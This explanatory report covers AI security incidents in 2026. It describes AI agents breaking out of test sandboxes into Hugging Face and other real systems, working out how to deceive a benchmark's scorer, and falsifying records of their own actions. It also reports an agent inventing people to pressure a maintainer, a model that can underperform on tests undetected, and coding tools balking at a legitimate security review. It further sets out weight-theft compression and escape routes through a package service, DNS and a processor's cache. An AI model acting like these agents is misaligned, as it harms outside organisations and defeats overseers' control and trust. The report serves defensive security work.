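Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much a thief could compress a model. Companies already compress models by a factor of up to about four to run them more cheaply. They can't go much further, because a compressed model has to work well and quickly each time someone uses it. A thief doesn't have this constraint, because the compressed copy can be useless in transit as long as the thief can repair it afterwards.

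The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. They recorded the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After decompressing the weights, they repaired the damage with a little further training.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion weights, using a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original model scored 56.5 per cent. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight scored 54.9 per cent after repair, while a copy compressed to the same size by a standard method scored 23.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. The repair used one billion tokens of text, compared with seven trillion in the original training. To check that the repair wasn't simply retraining the model from scratch, the researchers gave the same training to a model with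 random weights, which also scored about the same as guessing.

Brown and colleagues describe this as sixteenfold compression. Weights normally take 16 bits each, so 1.15 bits is closer to fourteenfold, but the difference hardly affects the argument. The results for a larger model give more reason for caution. The score for Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 per cent to 65.5 at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. The researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that a thief could shrink a larger model sixteenfold and keep nearly all of its ability.

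The study's most dramatic figure is 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. This figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully, so nobody knows how well it would have worked after such compression. The study has no direct evidence about the much larger models that states would most want to steal.

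To estimate the effect on a real theft, Brown and colleagues imagined a public service similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights and 100 million daily users. They assumed that an intruder had already reached the unencrypted weights but could use only a tiny part of the outgoing traffic, and that the defenders had a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day. If the service sends only text and the intruder can use the largest share of traffic they considered, the theft takes 6,000 days and has about a 1 in 400 chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold shortens the theft to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83 per cent. However, that much compression noticeably damages the model, and the calculation does not account for the possibility that defenders would notice the compression running on the servers.

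The type of output the service sends matters as much as compression. If each user also receives one picture a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about 118 days instead of 6,000. Half an hour of video per user would cut this to a few hours, because the weights are small compared with that much video data.

The researchers also tested three changes to the weights that might help a defender:

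- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent more costly.
- They rearranged the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker could cheaply undo this for a single layer of the model, although restoring a whole model seemed much harder.
- They hid a mark in the weights that recorded the time and place of the copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training.

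Brown and colleagues favour the hidden mark because it is cheap and survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark doesn't prevent theft by itself, though a developer could use it to tell which copy had leaked and when.

### Isolation, slow links and encrypted chips

An air gap removes the network connection, so compressing the weights no longer helps a remote thief. The remaining route is physical, and it is fast. Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough for a shirt pocket. An employee who carries one out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of about 27 gigabits a second, not counting the time it takes to fill the drive. An air-gapped developer therefore depends heavily on searches, disabled ports and the two-person rule. It also cannot serve customers from the isolated machines.

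A limit on outgoing bandwidth lets the model keep answering questions. The developer places it between the machines that hold the weights and everything else, preferably in hardware that an intruder can't reconfigure. Brown and colleagues consider such limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. Some of RAND's experts thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

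The number of users may explain part of that disagreement. In the study's example, each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For 100 million users that comes to 24 trillion bits a day, so every 16 hours the service legitimately sends out as much data as a one-trillion-weight model contains. A limit high enough for that many users can't protect the weights by itself, so the developer also has to check that the traffic consists of answers. A closed laboratory with 1,000 researchers who read the same amount could set its limit 100,000 times lower. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 183 years, or about 11 years after sixteenfold compression.

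A developer can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. It can also separate the language model from the programs that turn its output into speech or pictures. Then only text has to leave the machines that hold the weights, because the larger media files are generated elsewhere.

Encryption makes a stolen copy of the weights useless without the key. Developers can easily encrypt weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the server could copy them at that point. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to prove its identity and sign a statement of what software it is running. A separate system checks the statement and releases the key to the weights only if the chip and its software are the expected ones. The chip then decrypts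 the weights inside protected memory that the rest of the server can't read.

In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't yet ready for production use. Two years later it was still unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Redesigning a chip takes years, so developers that want better protection have to press manufacturers for it well in advance.

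For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work on AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights, similar to the device RAND had recommended, ranked eighth. Neither is among the first six of the paper's ten most cost-effective priorities, and cheaper work such as incident plans and shared guidance tops that list. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but the conflicts of interest they disclose mainly concern other recommendations, such as audits and standards.

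### What these defences don't stop

None of these measures prevents *distillation*, in which a rival trains an imitation on the answers of a commercially available model. The developer sends these answers out intentionally, so they pass a bandwidth limit, and encrypting the weights doesn't protect them. An air gap helps only while nobody outside can use the model.

In July 2026 two senior US officials, Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". They were responding to Kimi K3, a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. Brown and colleagues note that imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original, so stolen weights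 would still be more valuable. Developers can slow imitation by limiting how many questions each account may ask, a measure RAND includes from SL3 upwards.

Research know-how is also hard to contain. In a follow-up to its 2024 report, RAND observes that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, whereas a developer can gather its weights in a few places. An engineer can remember how a model works and take that knowledge to another employer, but can't memorise a trillion weights. A rival that gained the knowledge would still have to pay to train its own model.

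RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer has much less protection against its own government, whose intelligence services may be able to use legal powers or force to get the weights.

### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted one, arguably two, leaks of leading models, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the files spread from people who had received them with permission, so neither leak involved the kind of break-in an air gap is meant to prevent.

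No confirmed theft of model weights appears to have become public in 2026 either. The Hugging Face breach in July exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Skilled intruders often go undetected for years. A state that ran a stolen model only in its own laboratories would have no reason to reveal it, and a hidden mark in the weights would help expose the theft only if outsiders could examine the copy.

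## Keeping models that can hack away from outside systems

Unlike thefts of weights, break-ins by the models themselves became public in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computers of outside organisations, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people.

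### Why tests of hacking are risky

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a machine in a practice network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the model has to exploit a flaw in a particular program to obtain the flag.

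Testers usually switch off some safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. A commercial model runs with filters against dangerous requests, standing instructions from the developer and automatic monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

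Hacking tests are also harder to monitor because the tester tells the model to attack. If an agent doing office work starts guessing passwords, something has gone wrong, and a monitor can stop the agent. In a hacking test, guessing passwords is the assignment, so a harmless run and a harmful one can look the same until someone checks who owns the target machine.

A model can't easily tell from a realistic target that it has left a cybersecurity exercise, because useful practice networks also look real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that such networks commonly include realistic details.

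Very hard tasks add to the danger. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026, and some of them may have no solution. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on such tasks and that some tried increasingly risky methods instead.

Developers also run so many of these tests that rare failures happen. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate depends heavily on how testers set up each exercise, but even a barrier that fails only once in 10,000 runs would fail about 14 times in that many runs.

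### Connections left open by mistake

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. All six runs involved practice environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest cases dated from April, and neither company had noticed them.

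Irregular also tested models for the other three developers. OpenAI disclosed that a model had exploited a real website during one of those tests. Meta blamed an error by Irregular for a break-in by one of Meta's models, according to Reuters (2026). Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google had known since July but thought the cases didn't warrant disclosure, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a chronology of such incidents.

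| Developer and model | What the model reached | Disclosed harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials copied; access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | A public registry of software packages | A malicious package ran on 15 systems; the model used a security company's credentials to go further | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
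| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Break-in to the application | Stopped |
| OpenAI, unnamed model | A website with the same name as the fictional target | Break-in to the website | Mistook it for part of the exercise |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | One company | Changes to internal systems, according to Mann's source | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies | Access to protected systems; no harm, according to Google | Stopped, according to Google |

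Only the newest of the three Anthropic models stopped by itself, and it did so after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Stopping after a break-in can limit the damage, but it doesn't protect the first system a model enters.

A physical gap would have prevented the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases in the table, because those models used an open connection. It would probably have prevented Google's cases too, since they happened at the same testing company.

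An air gap would have been awkward to build, however. When an outside company supplies the practice network, the model's weights and the machines that execute its commands may belong to different companies, and the gap would have to enclose both. The testing company would have to either receive a copy of the weights or bring its practice network to the developer.

Much cheaper measures might have been enough. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the error sooner. A physical gap is easier to verify because an inspector can look for a cable, whereas the settings of a practice network in the cloud may be split between two companies that each rely on the other. But inspectors sometimes miss a connection, as with the forgotten management controller in an isolated server.

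The cases shared a weakness because all four developers used the same testing company, Irregular. When a testing company uses the same setup for several clients, any mistake in that setup affects all of them, and each client may assume that another has already checked the network.

### A permitted service that led outward

The attack on Hugging Face was far larger, and began with a connection that OpenAI had deliberately provided. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, and many of them had no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service. That service could fetch files from the internet, which left the agents indirectly connected to it.

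The problem began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were using flaws in the service to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator powers over it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

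On 4 July the package service collapsed under the load from the agents. OpenAI took it offline, removed the exposed credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through another flaw in the same service.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated through the package service between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

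Most of these agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In a separate summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 5 per cent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running here with reduced safeguards.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

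The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

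Agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

A strict air gap would have protected Hugging Face. Staff would have carried the software packages in on disks, and the package service would have had no route to the internet. Agents could still have exploited the service and left each other messages on it, but they could not have reached systems outside the isolated network.

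An air gap around OpenAI's whole research network would not have protected the company's own cluster from the agents, because both would have been inside it. To protect the cluster, OpenAI would have needed a smaller gap around the machines running the test.

The attack on the cluster also shows a weakness of isolating systems through settings instead of physically. Once the agents had administrator control, they created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed a limited part of it to the internet. An intruder with enough control can change any setting an administrator can, but can't add a physical connection that doesn't exist.

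A physical gap also works when nobody is watching or when staff misread an alert. After the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, eleven days passed before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and staff had missed or misjudged earlier warnings.

The public evidence on how the barriers failed comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes, including the training that may have encouraged it.

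### Internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, AISI compared two practice networks by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents internet access from the start, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. The first took place three days before the alert.

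Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A single agent also took most of the actions during one long effort, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it sent malicious files to real people. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

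Some of the test instructions misled the agent into concluding that the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

An air gap would have prevented all 19 actions, but also the test AISI wanted to run. Staff could have carried in the hacking tools but couldn't have reproduced everything a human attacker finds online, so an offline test might have underestimated what the model could do for a criminal.

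AISI could also have allowed connections only to a short list of addresses. The institute already used detailed network controls in other tests, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider the exception as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, which is close to the isolation by default that scientists requested in October. A short list is safer than open access, but OpenAI's package service was also a limited exception, and any permitted machine that forwards requests can become a way out.

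Other work requires internet access. OpenAI also trained agents on web research, using connections that were supposed to be controlled. According to Willison, these agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. An air gap would have prevented this, but it would also have made live web research impossible.

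### Poor sandboxes or stronger models

Commentators disagree about what these incidents mean for software barriers. In the TechRadar article *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one.

He tried to rate OpenAI's sandbox on the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scale published in March 2026. It scores seven parts of a sandbox, including its network boundary and its handling of credentials, from 0 to 4. A 0 means that nothing enforces the limit, and a 4 means that the restricted resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network device. An air-gapped system would score 4 for its network boundary. He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which means that software enforced it and a program inside couldn't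 simply ignore it, but an operator could reconfigure it. He couldn't rate much of the rest because OpenAI had disclosed too little.

The scale gives some reason to doubt his conclusion. To count as protected against data theft, a sandbox must score at least 2 each for files, network and credentials. A network boundary like the one that failed at OpenAI would meet the network requirement. If "properly built" means meeting that threshold, a properly built boundary might have failed too.

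OpenAI's own findings are better evidence for the engineering explanation. The company had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That somewhat overstates what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. The agents that took over the research cluster also used a flaw that was already public, so faster updates might have stopped that step. Alderson, a technology commentator, found the sandboxing of another group of OpenAI's agents very poor.

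Other observers expect software barriers to weaken as models get better at finding flaws. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox. It succeeded three times, even after he had fully updated the software. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes of relying on a virtual machine, "It won't work." The Trail of Bits test used one researcher's ordinary work machine, so it is weak evidence about a sandbox that specialists have stripped down and hardened.

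Most of the 2026 incidents don't show how well a sound barrier would have held. The models at Irregular and AISI had an open connection, and no agent at AISI tried to break out of its sandbox. These cases do support the engineering explanation in the sense that people made avoidable mistakes.

The Hugging Face incident tested a barrier, with mixed results. OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package service. The weak point was an exception that OpenAI had chosen to make, and the company has since removed the package service from that environment. OpenAI had just repaired that service and closed the known routes, but agents found another in about a day, so ordinary repair was too slow to contain them.

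A sandbox that seems strong when one agent attacks it may be weak against a large group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery is soon available to all of them.

Adding barriers helps if they fail for different reasons. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting through both is 0.25 per cent. If both rely on the same operating system, one flaw may open both, leaving the chance close to 5 per cent. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and recommends using several independent controls without assuming that any of them is fully robust.

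The engineering explanation fits most of what went wrong in 2026, but it is less useful for designing future tests. A laboratory can fix a bad setting or remove an unnecessary service, but it can't know how many undiscovered flaws remain in the software it keeps. It also doesn't know how good the model is at finding them, which is why it is testing the model. The case for a physical gap is strongest in these tests, because a model that escaped from its virtual machine would still have no connection to the outside. But any guard or other device that handles data at the boundary remains a possible target.

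### What an air gap leaves unsolved

An air gap leaves everything inside it exposed to the model, including the test itself. The agents at OpenAI researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt reports that at least 96 of the records the investigators had, more than 7 per cent, contained false results that agents had planted by pretending to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. More skilful falsification could lead a laboratory to believe that a dangerous model was safe to release, even if the air gap held.

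Agents isolated from the world as a group can still communicate with each other. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. To prevent this inside an air-gapped building, the laboratory would need to give each agent its own copy of any service that could store a message. Developers share such services because separate copies take more machines and more work.

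A model could also try to get a harmful file out by persuading the staff who review its output that the file is a routine result. The evidence for this danger is indirect. At AISI, an agent used false identities to pressure a stranger, which suggests that a model may manipulate people without being told to. However, Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected to contacting a real person in that way.

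After release, customers connect the model to email, documents and other companies' systems. The developer restores the model's safeguards, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that OpenAI's agents changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared place. He argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents could pass harmful instructions from one to the next in the same way.

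Isolated tests may make it harder to predict how a model will behave after release. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation and went ahead. In an air-gapped test, that conclusion would have been correct and the action harmless. The tester would have learned that the model could carry out the attack, but not whether it would stop when the target was real.

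## Which AI systems can be isolated, and at what cost

An air gap causes little disruption to a system that rarely has to communicate, but a great deal to one built to answer the public's questions. AI developers have systems of both kinds. They store finished weights, train new models, test them for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and sell access to them.

| System | Connections it needs | What full isolation would break | Closest partial measure |
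|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Almost none until someone loads them | Quick copying to the machines that serve customers | Encrypted copies |
| Training run | Very fast links between chips; a supply of data, software and practice tasks | Practice on the live web; remote work by researchers | A saved copy of the web |
| Dangerous-capability test | The model, its tools and machines to attack | Tests that depend on the live internet | Decoy targets in a simulated network |
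| Public service | A route to every customer | The service itself | No network access where the model's commands run |

### Stored weights

A file of model weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, so it needs a connection only when the developer saves it after training and copies it to the machines that will run it. Staff can make both transfers on encrypted disks. To serve a 2-terabyte model from 20 data centres, a developer would need 20 small drives and trusted couriers for each new version. This would be inconvenient but manageable for a company that releases a major model every few months. No developer appears to have published the cost of keeping an isolated archive of weights.

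An isolated archive protects only the copies of a model stored inside it, so the copies that serve customers still need encryption, secure hardware and limits on outgoing data. In August 2026 OpenAI listed stronger weight protection and encryption among its new restrictions for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Training runs

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a huge prepared collection that staff can bring in before the run starts. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model being trained as an agent has to practise on websites, software and code, so most of the need for outside connections comes from RL.

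The chips also need fast links to each other. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol the company developed with five chip and computing firms to move data between processors faster and more reliably. Such links are compatible with an air gap if it encloses the whole cluster.

Researchers are harder to isolate. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, whose job the company has confirmed, wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which draw on many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the security benefit would justify that burden for a company acting alone.

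Adler's description fits the strictest kind of air gap. Under the draft SL5 standard, encrypted links could connect distant offices to the isolated network, so researchers wouldn't have to move.

OpenAI chose a less disruptive compromise. In a statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said it had removed live internet access for all its most advanced models during training. It had built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages, where agents can still use browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says training and most testing don't require the live internet.

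This is good evidence that developers can train agents without the live web, since OpenAI sells agents that browse and has a commercial reason to train them well. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of models trained on live pages with models trained on saved ones. A model also can't learn from a saved page how an online shop responds to an order, so engineers have to simulate the shop.

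OpenAI had teams of its own hacking agents look for ways out of an offline environment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's finding that software flaws and bad settings let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". Those flaws could lead to the internet only because a connection existed, so the environment was not air-gapped.

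OpenAI adds that the agents found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the protection depends partly on a quick response. Under rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore do a lot in the hour that may pass between detection and a pause.

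The agents also found a way to signal to each other through a processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One agent changed its contents, and another measured how long data took to load. An air gap wouldn't prevent this, so a developer would have to run the agents on separate processors, which takes more hardware.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A hacking test needs a model, its tools and some machines to attack, and all of these can fit on one isolated network. Tests also involve fewer people than training, which makes them easier to isolate. The main exceptions are tests of what a model can do with the live internet, such as AISI's in July, and tests on an outside company's practice network.

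Decoys can make up for some of the lost realism. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with *honeypots* (decoy targets) planted in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did so in none. Because the environment was simulated, OpenAI could measure whether a model attacks targets outside its task without putting a real company at risk.

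Astra's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, partly because OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran. If something never happens in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so 100 clean tests can't rule out a rate of 3 per cent. Astra may also have recognised the decoys. News Anyway, a website that summarised OpenAI's safety report on the model, says Astra can deliberately underperform in some tests without being caught.

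Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Services used by the public

Fully air-gapping ChatGPT would cut off the more than 900 million people who use it every week. An organisation that wants to run a model behind its own air gap needs a copy of the weights. It can negotiate for one, as the US military has done, or download an open-weight model.

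A developer can still isolate the machine that executes the model's commands. OpenAI lets customers run agents based on GPT-6 Astra in a sandbox with network access switched off. In the company's example, the customer sends a small data file with the request, and the agent runs a program on the file and saves a summary. An agent confined this way can't easily attack an outside machine, but it also can't look anything up or download a missing program.

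OpenAI offers organisations a version of ChatGPT's web search that uses only saved pages. The company recommends it for general research but not for work that needs the latest information, a particular web address or evidence fit for an audit. ChatGPT may be unable to open a page that hasn't been saved.

Neither measure stops a person from asking for an attack program and running it on their own computer. OpenAI addresses that danger with refusals, monitoring and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It planned to give access to those abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

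### What developers stopped and restarted

OpenAI halted different parts of its work at different times after the Hugging Face attack.

| Start of the pause (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | Code execution fairly quickly, under tighter limits; other work case by case |
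| Early August | Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | Some by 18 August, when many workloads were still paused |
| Announced on 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Announced on 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training of its most advanced models | 1 October |

The August pause didn't stop all research, as OpenAI acknowledged, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

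OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service can't by itself give an agent internet access. This addresses the July failure, in which the agents escaped through the package service alone. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to all hacking-related work.

The September pause began after a model found a way out of the offline world by exploiting a mistake in the Domain Name System (DNS) settings. DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The name in a lookup can contain a short message, and the reply can carry one back. Administrators can easily overlook DNS when they block internet traffic, because a lookup seems harmless.

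Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, according to News Anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training was still in place in late October, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). The company gave no date for restoring access when it announced the ban. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the ban to the series of incidents.

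Outsiders have checked only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

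### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but hasn't given a total. News Anyway, citing Axios, reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

The clearest figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the amount varies widely between tasks. Monitoring is part of software containment, but an air gap wouldn't entirely remove the need for this extra computing, because developers would still want to know what agents were doing inside the isolated system.

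Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the harm to other organisations, but it gives a rough idea of how much better isolation could save by preventing one containment failure.

The two-week pause in August and the 11-day pause in September total 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. The affected RL training was delayed by roughly that long, but OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for other work. Most of the lost time also went into repairing and testing the isolation, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat in full each year.

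Duplicated hardware could cost much more, though no developer appears to have published a figure. A company with a separate cluster for dangerous tests can't use those chips to serve customers between tests without connecting them to an outside network. If the cluster is busy only 30 per cent of the time, each useful hour costs more than three times as much as on a cluster in constant use.

Evidence that isolation slows updates comes mainly from government networks, such as the four months before o3 reached Los Alamos, and contracts and approvals may explain part of that delay. No one has a good measurement of how much realism tests lose under isolation. A tester would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without live internet access, and the runs with access would carry the risk that isolation is supposed to remove.

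Restrictions on public services also affect people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop harmless tasks, including defensive security work. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that coding tools based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol balked at a security review of its author's open-source project. Hugging Face had a similar problem while responding to the July attack and turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

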